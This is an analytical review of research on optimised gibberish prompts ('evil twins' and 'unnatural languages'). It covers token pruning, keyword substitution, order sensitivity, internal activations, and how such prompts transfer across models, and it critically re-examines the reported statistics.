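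### The last token

Pruning almost never removed the last token. One prompt for Pythia-1.4B opens with "California drones operate airlines", followed by gibberish, and ends in "license from". The model continues with "the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)." The last two words of the prompt lead naturally into this output, though the prompt as a whole is a jumble.

Rakotonirina and colleagues checked this on a larger scale by looking up pairs of neighboring tokens in the Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models. Most pairs inside the gibberish prompts never occur there, but the pair formed by the last token of the prompt and the first token of the continuation is about as common as a pair in ordinary text. On Pythia-1.4B, the last token also matched the last token of the original sentence in 11.1% of cases. The other tokens that survived pruning appeared anywhere in the original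 sentence only 2.25% of the time, and the deleted tokens appeared there 0.66% of the time.

The final token affects the next token's probabilities most directly, because these models calculate them at the final position, starting from that token's embedding. Earlier tokens can contribute only through what the layers carry over from their positions. When a prompt must produce one exact continuation, a wrong first word also makes the rest of the continuation go wrong.

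In their 2025 study of 17 open models, Melamed and colleagues found the same concentration with a different measure. They deleted one token at a time and gave each an influence score,

sᵢ = d(p ‖ p₋ᵢ)

where p₋ᵢ is the prompt without token i. In both twins and natural prompts, one token had by far the largest score. On their small story model, deleting the final period of "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." scored 14.8, and deleting "Tom" scored 7.65. The twin of that sentence also ends in a period, and deleting it scored 16.23.

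The period's score of 14.8 means that removing the period makes a typical reply about 2.7 million times less likely. Without it, the sentence is unfinished, and the model will most likely add one before going on, so every sampled reply that starts with a new sentence becomes very improbable. The twin needs its period for the same reason, which has little to do with what the twin means.

The last word of a request should matter less when a chat template follows it, because the template's fixed tokens then come right before the reply. The 2025 results point that way. The top-scoring tokens were most often punctuation in base models and nouns in instruction-tuned models. At lower ranks, nouns were the largest group in all the models. Natural prompts depended similarly on punctuation and nouns.

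### Keywords and fillers

Every token left after pruning is needed in the sense that something has to fill its position. To test whether it has to be that particular token, Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced each token with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the Pile and counted how many substitutes left the continuation unchanged.

Tokens on Pythia-6.9B had an average of 302.8 substitutes, but the median was 15. A minority could be replaced by hundreds or thousands of the 10,000 candidates, which pulled the average up. Rakotonirina and colleagues call the inflexible tokens keywords and the flexible ones fillers. There is no sharp boundary between them, and 50 substitutes is just the cutoff they use for coloring their examples.

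If keywords work through their meaning, their few substitutes should be related in meaning. Rakotonirina and colleagues tested this with FastText, which represents words as vectors so that related words lie close together. They excluded tokens such as digits and symbols, for which FastText is unreliable. Substitutes for a token that accepted only a few were closer to one another than substitutes for a token that accepted many, and substitutes for the most flexible tokens had no consistent meaning. For example, in a prompt that ends "unbelievable deep intuitive" and produces the continuation "understanding of the human condition", replacing "unbelievable" with "lands" does not change the output.

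Some fillers probably still carry a little information. The substitutes that turned up most often in the large sets include many numbers and common surnames, such as Smith, Brown and Moore. The researchers suspect that these slots require some number or some name, but that it hardly matters which one. If so, these fillers can be swapped for others of the same kind, but they differ from tokens that have no effect on the model.

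The four researchers also labeled 1,971 tokens by hand as important or unimportant after reading the prompt and its continuation. On a sample of about 50 tokens, all four agreed on 63.3%, and at least three agreed on 89.8%. Coin flips would give 12.5% and 62.5%. Tokens they judged important had a median of 2 substitutes. For the unimportant ones, the paper's text gives a median of 15, but a table in its appendix gives 35. The figure of 35 is more plausible, because the median over all tokens is 15 and should fall between the medians of the two groups.

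People can often tell which tokens matter once they have seen the continuation, but they aren't very good at it. The tokens labeled important had 163.4 substitutes on average, so some of them were very easy to replace. The labelers had also written the paper and knew what they hoped to find, and nobody tested whether people could pick out the keywords without seeing the continuation.

The best evidence that keywords work through their meaning comes from word swaps that changed the continuation only slightly. One gibberish prompt for Pythia-6.9B contains "Phoenix", and the model's continuation includes "the largest city in Arizona". Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changes this to "the largest city in Canada". In another prompt, replacing "mushrooms" with "face" changes "the color of the mushroom" to "the color of the face".

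Such cases are uncommon. On Pythia-1.4B, only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation. Rakotonirina and colleagues also used FastText to check whether, in these cases, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one. On Pythia-6.9B, the new token was closer to the new word 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the token it replaced. If meaning played no part, both figures should be around 50%, so the tendency is real but weak. The word-vector measure is crude, though, and may not capture links like the one between Toronto and Canada well.

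### Why both results can hold

Replacing a token with the unknown token tests only one substitute, and an unusual one. If only 500 of the 10,000 most common tokens can replace a filler token without changing the output, a test with one fixed replacement will usually show the filler as sensitive. Models also rarely or never see the unknown token in ordinary text, so inserting it may disturb the computation for reasons unrelated to the token it replaced. Rakotonirina and colleagues similarly attribute their "more nuanced picture" to the wide range of replacements they tried.

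The two studies also count different things as a change, one a nonzero KL divergence and the other a different continuation. Suppose a prompt gives one next word a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative 0.1, and swapping a token changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The most probable word is the same, so the continuation does not change and the swap counts as harmless by the second criterion. The KL divergence at that word is still 0.23 nats, and would total 2.3 nats if the same thing happened at ten words in a row. Very few tokens in any prompt will therefore count as idle if the test is zero divergence, and more will if the test is an identical continuation.

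The prompts were also built for different purposes. A twin has to make 100 varied replies probable, which takes more information than fixing one short continuation, so more of its tokens probably affect the output.

The 2025 study helps to separate these explanations. Melamed and colleagues again used twins and KL divergence, but deleted tokens instead of inserting the unknown token. This time most tokens had little influence, which they describe as consistent with the fillers that Rakotonirina and colleagues had found. In the 20-token twin of the sentence about Tom, the final period scored 16.23, "Bee" 2.75, "dancers" 0.74, and the other 17 tokens at most 0.74 each. Since the objective and the measure were much the same as in 2024, the unknown token itself probably accounts for a good part of the earlier result, though the models and prompts also changed.

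One of those 17 tokens is "Tom", the only word that the twin visibly shares with the original sentence. Deleting it from the original scored 7.65. In the twin, it matters less than "Bee" and "dancers", which have no obvious connection to Tom or the grass. This is only one example, and "Bee" may work as a character's name at the start of a story. But it suggests that the readable words in a twin are not necessarily the ones that matter.

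Deleting one token at a time cannot show the effect of deleting all 17 low-scoring tokens together, and their small effects could add up to a large one. The greedy pruning on Pythia-6.9B removed tokens cumulatively, and it stopped after two or three of the ten. A gibberish prompt with one dominant token and many weak ones can therefore keep working after most single deletions but fail when several tokens are deleted together.

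### Token order

Gibberish prompts depend on the order of their tokens, including those before the last one. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled all the tokens in prompts for Pythia-6.9B, the continuations had an average BLEU of 0.03 against the original. Keeping the last token in place raised the score only to 0.06. Results were similar for the other five models, with no average above 0.09. The researchers had expected shuffling the earlier tokens to do little harm, as it would if a gibberish prompt were just a bag of keywords with a good last token.

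They suggest that the prompts contain short sequences that should stay together, partly because many tokens are pieces of words. To check this, they took the pairs of neighboring tokens in the prompts that also occur in the Pile, in either order, and compared how common the two orders were there. The prompt's order was the more common one in 60.5% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance, so the search seems to pick up some natural local order, but not much.

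Pruned natural prompts did no better, scoring 0.02 with all tokens shuffled and 0.03 with the last token kept in place. All these scores are too close to zero to be much evidence of which kind of prompt is more fragile.

In 2024, Melamed and colleagues more directly compared how sensitive natural prompts and their gibberish twins are to token order. They randomly shuffled both prompts in each pair many times and measured how far each shuffled prompt had moved from its intact version. They call the share of shuffles in which the twin moved less than the natural prompt w. The statistic U is the share of pairs in which w is above one half, with ties counting as half. If U is 1, the natural prompt was more order-sensitive in every pair, and if it is 0, the twin always was.

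| Model | Start of the search | U | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all seven sizes tested | Cold | 1.00 | 0.95 or 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Phi-2 | Warm | 0.97 | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Gemma 2B, instruction-tuned | Warm | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.89 |
| Gemma 2B, instruction-tuned | Cold | 0.63 | 0.52 to 0.71 |
| Vicuna 7B | Cold | 0.52 | 0.42 to 0.62 |
| Vicuna 7B | Warm | 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.48 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | Warm | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.33 |

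Melamed and colleagues conclude that order sensitivity depends on the model family. They find no significant difference between twins and natural prompts on Vicuna, although the interval for the warm-started twins lies just below one half, which would make them slightly more order-sensitive. Warm starts don't explain the pattern, because they raised U on Gemma and lowered it on Vicuna.

The results also correspond to how the models were trained. Pythia and Phi-2 are base models, and the other three are instruction-tuned. In a base model's natural prompt, shuffling usually moves the closing punctuation away from the end, and the influence scores show how much that matters. A chat template would protect a natural request from this damage. But the twins on base models also depend on their last tokens, so this explanation is incomplete, and two families of base models are too few to be sure the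 pattern is real.

U also only compares the two kinds of prompt. It could be 1.00 on Pythia even if shuffling the gibberish twins removes nearly all their effect, as long as the natural prompts lose even more. The BLEU scores suggest roughly this, since gibberish on Pythia-6.9B scored very slightly higher after shuffling than natural text did.

### Rare tokens

In their 2025 study, Melamed and colleagues had the training text for two of the models, the story model and Pythia-1.4B, so they could look up how common each token was. The tokens in twins were mostly rarer than those in the natural prompts.

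The twins' tokens were also more evenly distributed than those of the natural prompts. In ordinary text, a few tokens such as "the" make up a large share of the total, so the entropy of the token distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, is well below its maximum. Melamed and colleagues divided the entropy by that maximum, so a score of 1 would mean that all tokens were equally common. On Pythia, the natural prompts scored 0.80 and the twins 0.93, compared with 0.71 and 0.90 on the story model.

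Melamed and colleagues suggest that rare tokens may be undertrained and therefore give a stronger signal during the search. They connect this with "glitch tokens", which occur so rarely in training that models behave oddly when given them. This is a conjecture, and the search may simply pick rare tokens because there are so many of them. Most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, since a few common ones make up most of any text. A search that can put any token in any position will therefore end up with many rare ones, especially in positions where hundreds of tokens would work equally well. Comparing the rarity of high-scoring and low-scoring tokens would help decide between the two explanations, but they do not report that comparison.

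### What happens inside the model

Two prompts can produce nearly the same output distribution through different computations. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, looked for such differences in two OPT models from Meta, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They used templates for retrieving facts, such as which continent a place belongs to, rather than twins with matching outputs. The templates were sentences written by people, five-token gibberish from AutoPrompt, or soft prompts. The larger model answered correctly 28.8% of the time with the human sentences, 46.1% with the gibberish and 58.0% with the soft prompts.

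Each layer of these models contains thousands of units that switch on for some inputs and not for others. For each pair of prompts for the same task, Kervadec and colleagues divided the number of units that both prompts switched on by the number that at least one switched on. This overlap was 33% to 66% for prompts of the same kind and 13% to 26% for prompts of different kinds. A simple classifier could also identify a prompt's kind from the activity in any one layer, even on tasks it had not been trained on.

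Kervadec and colleagues then examined what the units typical of each kind of prompt respond to. Units typical of human prompts responded mostly to ordinary words, including many function words and inflected verbs. On the smaller model, units typical of gibberish responded largely to terms from computer code, such as "iterator" and "handler". They take this as a sign that only natural prompts use "a genuinely linguistic circuit". But their filter left just four units typical of gibberish in each model, which is very little evidence for a claim about circuits. On the larger model, those four units responded to many more regular words, and the overlap between kinds of prompt also tended to be higher.

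In a more solid check, they ran the same search on three copies of the larger model with random, untrained weights, and the resulting gibberish scored 0% in nearly all cases. Gibberish prompts therefore rely on something the model learned in training, not just on its architecture.

In 2025, Melamed and colleagues studied the same question with actual twins and a wider range of models. At each layer, they trained a classifier on a few individual numbers from the model's internal state at the last token. It separated twins from natural prompts with high accuracy, but its accuracy was close to guessing when they gave it two sets of natural prompts, or natural prompts and random ones. The result for random prompts is odd, since random tokens should be easy to tell from English, and the paper does not explain it. The classifier might succeed on twins simply because of their final punctuation,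 since it uses the state at the last token and a twin may end in "?)." where the natural prompt ends in a period.

Melamed and colleagues expected the features that separate natural prompts from their gibberish twins to matter more for the twins. To test this, they set the top features at each layer to zero and measured how much the ten most probable next tokens changed. Zeroing these features changed the predictions much more than zeroing random ones, but in most layers the effect was about as large for natural prompts as for twins. This counts against a separate mechanism for gibberish. Both kinds of prompt seem to depend on the same features, with different values, which is compatible with the low overlap that Kervadec and colleagues measured in a different part of the network.

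Finally, they compared the predictions for a twin and its natural prompt after each layer. They converted the last token's state into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the final one, and computed the KL divergence between the two prompts' distributions. On instruction-tuned models, the predictions started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. On base models, the predictions tended to differ from the early layers on and also converged near the end.

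Some of this follows from the setup. The filter kept only twins with a divergence of 10 or less, so the two predictions had to be fairly close by the last layer. The similar start on instruction-tuned models may come from the chat template. If the searches kept the template, as in the 2024 experiments, the last token was the same for both prompts, and the early layers had not yet brought in much from the words before it. The probabilities read from a middle layer are also only a rough indication of what the model is computing there, because the model never uses that layer's state to choose a token directly. The setup does not determine how late the predictions converge. For most of the network, the state at the last token differs between a twin and its natural prompt, and only the last few layers turn the two states into similar predictions.

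## How well gibberish twins work on other models

The search for a twin rewards a string only for working on the source model, so any effect on other models is a by-product. Such transfer could be useful, because the search cannot run on closed models. Melamed and colleagues suggest finding twins on open models and then using them on closed ones.

Two experiments tested transfer. One gave twins found on Vicuna to a range of chat models and used GPT-4 to grade the replies. The other moved twins between Pythia models of different sizes and computed KL divergences. The grades and the KL divergences measure different things, and confusing them makes the results easy to misread.

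### Fourteen models graded by GPT-4

Melamed and colleagues took 100 warm-started twins found on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and tested them on 14 models, including Vicuna itself. The others included Google's Gemini Pro, two of Anthropic's Claude 3 models and three commercial models from the French company Mistral. A target model receives a twin as plain text, splits it with its own tokenizer and normally places it in its own chat template, so it may not process the exact tokens found by the search.

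GPT-4 then graded each reply against the original request. A 1 meant the reply did not answer the request at all, a 2 that it got the general idea, and a 3 that it "faithfully answers the prompt". The table shows how many of the 100 replies received each grade.

| Model | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 17 | 8 | 75 |
| Vicuna 7B (source model) | 7 | 22 | 71 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 5 | 24 | 71 |
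| mistral-small | 21 | 12 | 67 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 7 | 28 | 64 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 8 | 27 | 64 |
| Vicuna 13B | 8 | 27 | 64 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 31 | 6 | 63 |
| GPT-4 | 31 | 7 | 62 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38 | 8 | 54 |
| mistral-medium | 16 | 30 | 54 |
| mistral-tiny | 24 | 22 | 53 |
| OpenHermes-13B | 28 | 19 | 53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 59 | 5 | 36 |

(Four rows add up to 99, which the paper does not explain. OpenHermes-2.5 here is a chat model, not the instruction collection of the same name.)

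Melamed and colleagues correctly report that more than half of the twins earned the top grade on every model except Claude 3 Haiku. The average across the 13 models other than the source was 60 out of 100. But with only 100 prompts, chance alone can shift a count near 55 by about 10 in either direction, so the four models at 53 or 54 could easily fall below half on another set of prompts.

The models fail in different ways. GPT-4 gave 31 replies that missed the request entirely and only 7 that were partly right, while the Llama 2 chat models missed entirely on 7 or 8 and were partly right on 27 or 28. Some commercial models may respond to garbled text by asking the user what it means, which would earn a 1, while smaller open models guess at an answer. This is a conjecture, because Melamed and colleagues don't report what the failed replies said. If it is right, Claude 3 Haiku's 36 is partly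 due to requests for clarification, and the figure may understate how often the model picked up the topic. Vicuna is based on Llama 2, so the Llama rows test transfer to close relatives.

Size and general ability do not predict the grades either. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5, mistral-medium got fewer top grades than mistral-small, and the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna got fewer than the 7-billion-parameter version.

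### What the grades leave out

A twin is supposed to reproduce an output distribution, but the grades only measure whether a reply suits the request. Their three-point scale can't distinguish a close match from a loose paraphrase. For example, GPT-4's readable guess at the star request was a much worse match than the gibberish twin by KL divergence, but almost any chat model would answer that guess with a decent account of star formation, which would probably earn a 3.

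A twin can also get a low grade even when it reproduces the original prompt's outputs well. One of the original requests is a puzzle that indirectly describes a certain Saturday and asks what day it is today. If Vicuna usually gets this wrong, a perfect twin would reproduce the wrong answers and get a 1. A stronger model might solve the puzzle from the same twin and get a 3, although its replies would look nothing like Vicuna's. So the grades partly measure how good the target model is at the tasks.

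Some of the original prompts cannot be answered at all, such as "I started eating healthier." Another is just "Person 2:", apparently a fragment of a dialogue, and it is hard to say what a faithful answer to it would be.

The search tuned every token of the twins to Vicuna 7B, so Vicuna should have scored clearly highest if the table measured how well the twins reproduce their originals. But Gemini Pro scored four points higher, which is within chance, and OpenHermes-2.5 tied with Vicuna. Vicuna's score of 71 also means that 29 of the twins did not fully work on the model they came from. This fits the KL scores that Melamed and colleagues list in their appendix, assuming those scores are for the same 100 prompts. About 30 of the warm-started prompts there scored above 10 on Vicuna, the cutoff the group used a year later to discard failed searches. The worst, for a request to rewrite a sentence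 in the passive voice, scored 43.3. The transfer test has no such filter, so some of its failures are probably failures of the search.

The totals also don't show whether the same twins succeeded on every model. With 71 top grades on Vicuna and 62 on GPT-4, anywhere from 33 to 62 twins could have earned the top grade on both. The overlap between Vicuna and Claude 3 Haiku could be as small as 7. It would be more informative to know what share of the twins that worked on the source model also work on the target, but the published counts aren't enough to calculate this.

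Three comparisons are missing from the table, and each would change how to read it.

A row for the natural prompts would show the highest grade that a model could reasonably get. Some of these prompts would lose marks too, because prompts such as "Recall a memory from your childhood." and "Generate a list of clothes in your wardrobe" invite a model to reply that it has no childhood or wardrobe. Without this row, it is unclear whether Claude 3 Sonnet's 54 should be compared with a maximum of 100 or, say, 85.

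Testing GPT-4's readable guesses on the other models would show whether the search helps there at all. Each of the 100 twins started as one of these guesses, and the search improved the match for most of them on Vicuna. The guesses might well score higher than the twins for relevance on most of the other models, because those models can all process English. If so, the search made the prompts worse on most models other than Vicuna.

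Testing the readable words alone would show whether the gibberish contributes anything. At least four of the 100 "twins", including "Calculate 7 multiplied by 5.", contain no gibberish because the search returned GPT-4's guess unchanged. Others are English with some gibberish attached, such as "Define link building Sebast (,BU" for the question "What is a link building?", and a person could easily answer them. Melamed and colleagues illustrate transfer with Gemini Pro's reply to the twin of the AI request. That twin contains "problem", "caused", "use" and "AI" in that order, and a capable model could work out the request from those four words.

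Rakotonirina and colleagues cite an earlier study of another kind of machine-made prompt, which found that the prompts that transferred best contained more English words and were less sensitive to the order of their tokens. This too is what one would expect if the prompts affected the target model mainly through their readable words. Vicuna's cold-started twins would have been a stricter test, because they did not inherit any English from a guess, but Melamed and colleagues used only warm-started twins here.

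GPT-4 wrote the guesses that the searches started from, was one of the models tested, and graded every reply, including its own. Melamed and colleagues do not report checking any of the grades by hand. This probably matters less than the missing rows, since it is easy to tell whether a reply is about soil aeration, but it could affect the split between grades 2 and 3.

### Moving twins between sizes of one model

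The Pythia experiment uses a much stricter measure. The Pythia models share a design and saw the same training text in the same order, so they differ only in size. Melamed and colleagues took 100 sentences from HellaSwag, a collection of passages to be completed, and searched for a twin of each on seven of the models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. All of these searches were cold starts. They then measured every twin on every model by

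d_target(p\* ‖ p)

where p\* is the natural sentence, p is the twin found on the source model, and both output distributions come from the target model. The score shows how far the target's continuations of the twin are from its own continuations of the natural sentence. The natural prompt is therefore built into the measure as a perfect score of zero, which the GPT-4 grades lack.

Each row of the table is a source model and each column is a target model. The figures are average KL divergences over the 100 sentences, in nats, and lower is better.

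| Source | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1B | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 13.29 | 18.13 | 22.85 | 26.78 | 26.58 | 30.25 | 28.45 |
| 160M | 15.58 | 14.20 | 20.48 | 23.73 | 23.91 | 27.08 | 25.30 |
| 410M | 16.74 | 16.95 | 16.17 | 21.42 | 21.55 | 24.36 | 22.53 |
| 1B | 16.98 | 17.36 | 19.22 | 18.06 | 20.64 | 23.58 | 21.57 |
| 1.4B | 17.09 | 17.43 | 18.85 | 21.00 | 18.18 | 23.32 | 21.38 |
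| 2.8B | 17.74 | 18.38 | 20.15 | 22.52 | 21.74 | 20.97 | 22.26 |
| 6.9B | 17.96 | 18.82 | 20.88 | 22.71 | 22.25 | 24.74 | 19.72 |

Melamed and colleagues conclude that twins from small models transfer worse to large ones, while twins from large models "transfer very well to smaller ones". They base this on the ratio of a twin's score on the target model to its score on the source model. Moving twins from the 70-million-parameter model to the 6.9-billion-parameter model raises the average score from 13.29 to 28.45, a ratio of about 2.1. Moving them the other way lowers it from 19.72 to 17.96, a ratio of about 0.9. (They averaged the ratios of individual prompts, so their plotted values will differ a little from these ratios of averages.) Taken literally, the second ratio means that twins made on the largest model work better on the smallest model than on the largest.

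But the ratio compares scores on two different models, and small models give lower scores throughout. For every source from 1 billion parameters up, the lowest score in the row is on the 70-million model. Comparing figures within a column is fairer, because it shows how much worse a transferred twin does than a twin found on the target itself. On the 6.9-billion model, the twin from the 70-million model scores 28.45 and the native twin 19.72, so the transferred one is about 44% worse. On the 70-million model, the twin from the 6.9-billion model scores 17.96 and the native twin 13.29, so the transferred one is about 35% worse. The gap between the two directions is much smaller by this measure than by the ratio.

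Across all 42 transfers, the average loss is nearly the same whether the target is larger than the source (25%) or smaller (24%). Among the five models with at least 410 million parameters, the average loss is lower when the target is larger (14%) than when it is smaller (22%). The poor transfer from small to large comes from the two smallest models, whose twins do badly on every larger model.

Measured in nats instead of percentages, the twin from the 70-million model loses 8.7 on the 6.9-billion model, and the twin going the other way loses 4.7, so a real difference remains for that pair. The average loss over all pairs is 4.7 nats from smaller to larger models and 3.7 from larger to smaller. Here too the difference comes from the 70-million and 160-million models and reverses among the larger five. The averages are uncertain by about half a nat or more because scores varied widely from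 prompt to prompt, so small differences between cells mean little. The table supports the claim that very small models make poor sources, but not a general rule that transfer works better from larger to smaller models.

It is unclear why small models give lower scores. They may respond less specifically to any prompt. A model whose output did not depend on its prompt at all would give every twin a score of zero. A low score on a weak model can therefore mean either that the twin transferred well or that the model is barely sensitive to the difference between the prompts. The experiment has no control that would settle this, such as the score of a twin that belongs to a different sentence, so it is hard to judge how good 17.96 on the 70-million-parameter model is.

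The native twin has the lowest score in every column, so each twin's fit is partly specific to its source model. On average, a transferred twin scores 4.2 nats worse than a native one, which makes a typical continuation about 70 times less likely. The gap between the AI request and its warm-started twin on Vicuna is roughly the same size.

None of these twins are close matches to begin with, though. The best of the 42 transfers, from the 160-million-parameter model to the 70-million-parameter one, scores 15.58. That is well above the group's later cutoff of 10, as is the average score of the native twins for every model. The experiment shows that loose matches become somewhat looser on a sibling model. Transfer between these models should also be close to the best case, since they learned from identical data.

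### Why the two results cannot be combined

The GPT-4 grades cover many unrelated models but do not measure whether the replies match. The KL scores do measure this, but only for one family of base models. The two experiments also used different prompts and started their searches differently, so neither can supply the evidence missing from the other.

The gap was avoidable for some of the 14 models. The Llama 2, Vicuna and OpenHermes models have public weights, so researchers could compute each twin's KL divergence on them directly. This is harder for closed models because the calculation needs the probability of a given reply, which companies generally don't provide. A judge could instead compare a closed model's replies to the twin and to the natural prompt. That would come much closer to the definition of a twin than asking whether the reply to the twin answers the request.

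The measured transfer rate depends heavily on how closely the outputs must match. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) ran a small test that moved 100 three-token prompts from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The prompts produced the identical two-token output in 4% of cases and the same first token in 50%.

### The age of the evidence

These figures all describe models from 2023 and 2024. GW Engineering's *Prompts to Large Language Models Have Evil Twins* (2025), a university news item, includes one illustration of ChatGPT-4o giving the same response to natural prompts and their twins. It also says that twins "readily transfer between vastly different LLMs", which fits Gemini Pro's 75 better than Claude 3 Haiku's 36. George Washington University's project page repeats the claim that twins transfer across model families but gives no new measurements.

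Apparently no one has published a repeat of either experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The old results give little basis for predicting the outcome. Newer models may be better at interpreting garbled requests, but they may also be more likely to respond with a clarifying question. In the 2024 table, the more capable models did not do consistently better.

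## Gibberish versions of passages and instructions

The test that gave Vicuna's gibberish twins to 14 chat models didn't try the readable words alone, so it can't show whether the gibberish around those words added anything. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closer to that comparison in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They turned short passages into gibberish and asked models plain-English questions about them, then asked the same questions about the original passages with their words shuffled. They call the optimized strings "unnatural languages", though each string is a substitute for one particular text.

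### Strings that models can turn back into English

A twin has to make the replies to a prompt probable. A gibberish passage in this study instead has to let a model recover the original text. Write S for the original passage, x for a candidate string and t for a request to restore the text, such as "Translate the above sentences into natural languages". The search looks for the x with the highest value of

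Σ_M Σ_t log P_M(S | x, t)

where M runs over the source models, here instruction-tuned Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. Because the score adds up both models' log probabilities, a string that Mistral decodes perfectly and Vicuna can't decode at all scores badly.

The search is a variant of GCG. In each round, it draws candidates using each model's tokenizer and gradients, converts them all to text, and keeps the one with the best joint score. The string therefore has to work under two tokenizers, which the search for a twin doesn't require.

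The search starts from the passage's own words in shuffled order, with exclamation marks inserted at random. This start is closer to the original than GPT-4's guesses were for the twins, since it contains every original word. Most of the words usually remain after the search. For example, the gibberish version of "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week." opens with code symbols and "The", continues "stock baaelkrie@nuier priceungeureau got sich last '#GM;;heidisation Inc. weekestig %}20% durch", and ends with "GoldMine" among more code. Eight of the eleven original words remain, though "price" and "week" have extra letters attached. The missing words are "of", "increased" and "by", and "durch" is a German word that can mean "by".

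A math passage reads "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." Its gibberish version keeps all of these words and numbers but not their order. The 7 now comes before "seastar", and the 5 and the 14 are side by side before "starfish". A person who knows that starfish usually have five arms could probably still work out which number goes with which word.

To check the strings, Duan and colleagues had them translated back into English. About 56% of the factual passages and 66% of the math passages came back word for word. An automatic classifier judged that 86% of the factual passages and 65% of the math ones kept their meaning. The classifier evidently makes some mistakes, because every passage restored word for word keeps its meaning, so the math figure should be at least 66%. A good share of the strings lose something even when a model only has to restore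 the text.

### Questions about gibberish passages

The question-answering tests use two datasets. For SynContextQA, GPT-3.5 wrote short passages about companies and people that don't exist, so a model can't answer from memory. Each passage generally has one question about what happened and one about who did it. For the passage "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative", the questions are which initiative EcoGardens launched and which company launched it. A reply counts as correct if it contains an accepted keyword.

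SimGSM8K consists of 100 of the easier problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. The model has to combine the numbers in the passage to get the answer and can't copy it from the text.

The table shows the share of correct answers that Duan and colleagues measured with the original passage, the optimized gibberish and the shuffled words (including the exclamation marks). The questions were always in plain English.

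| Model | SynContextQA: original | Gibberish | Shuffled | SimGSM8K: original | Gibberish | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (source) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Vicuna 7B (source) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
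| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Average of the five targets | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

On the target models, shuffling the words of a SynContextQA passage lowers accuracy by 0.44, and the optimized gibberish recovers 0.26 of that, or about 59%. On SimGSM8K, shuffling lowers accuracy by 0.61, and the gibberish recovers 0.27, or about 44%. The search therefore produces prompts that work much better than shuffled words, even on models that weren't used in the search. This is better evidence for transfer than the GPT-4 grades of the twins, because the gibberish can be compared with both the original passage as a ceiling and the shuffled passage as a control.

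Duan and colleagues summarize the same results as shares of the models' original accuracy, reporting that the models recover 82.0% of it on SynContextQA and 61.6% on SimGSM8K. These percentages are calculated correctly, but shuffled words alone recover about 55% and 30%. *How AI Models Learn to Read* (2025), an article from NUS Computing, the university department of one of the researchers, mistakenly gives 61.6% as the accuracy itself, which was 54%. It also says that gibberish strings have no recognizable words, although the GoldMine string it prints contains "stock", "last" and "Inc."

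It is less clear how the gibberish outperforms the shuffled words. The search favors strings from which a model can restore the exact sentence, so the chosen string has to convey something about word order. It could do this by placing related words next to each other or by adding hints in other languages, as "durch" may be. It could also contain tokens that steer the models but mean nothing to people, and this possibility is the one relevant to non-semantic features. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. A simple test would be to score many random shuffles of each passage with the same objective and keep the best. If the best shuffle did nearly as well as the gibberish, most of the gain would come from ordinary words in a more helpful order.

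The two datasets also differ in how much the results depend on the source models. On SynContextQA, the source models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, do much better with the gibberish than the similarly sized Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, so the strings seem partly fitted to the models used in the search. On SimGSM8K, the two source models average 0.31 and the five targets average 0.54, with the large Llama highest at 0.75. General ability to interpret jumbled text probably matters more on SimGSM8K than whether the model was used in the search, which fits the idea that models interpret the strings through the ordinary words in them.

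Individual SimGSM8K scores need some caution because the dataset has only 100 questions. Llama 3 8B scores almost as well on the gibberish math problems as on the originals (0.50 against 0.58), but only because its score on the originals is strangely low. When Duan and colleagues put the passage in one message and the question in the next, the same model scored 0.77 on the originals and 0.40 on the gibberish. In that two-message version, the gibberish recovered about 68% of the average loss from shuffling on SynContextQA but only about 31% on SimGSM8K.

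Duan and colleagues also tested base models to check whether the effect depends on chat training, which teaches models to cope with messy requests. With eight worked examples in plain English before each problem, Mistral 7B scored 0.71 on the original math passages and 0.38 on the gibberish, and Llama 3 8B scored 0.87 and 0.42. With only one example, the gibberish scores dropped to 0.23 and 0.33. These models clearly get some information from the gibberish without instruction tuning, but there is no shuffled control for them, so it is hard to say how much of that comes from the search.

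### Pruned passages as another control

In an appendix, Duan and colleagues compare their gibberish with pruned passages. They kept only the 30%, 50% or 70% of tokens that most affected a model's output, and in some versions they inserted random tokens to make the text look stranger. On SimGSM8K, the best of these versions scored 0.28 on Llama 3 70B, compared with 0.75 for the gibberish. The researchers take this as a sign that the gibberish preserves a structure that models need for reasoning.

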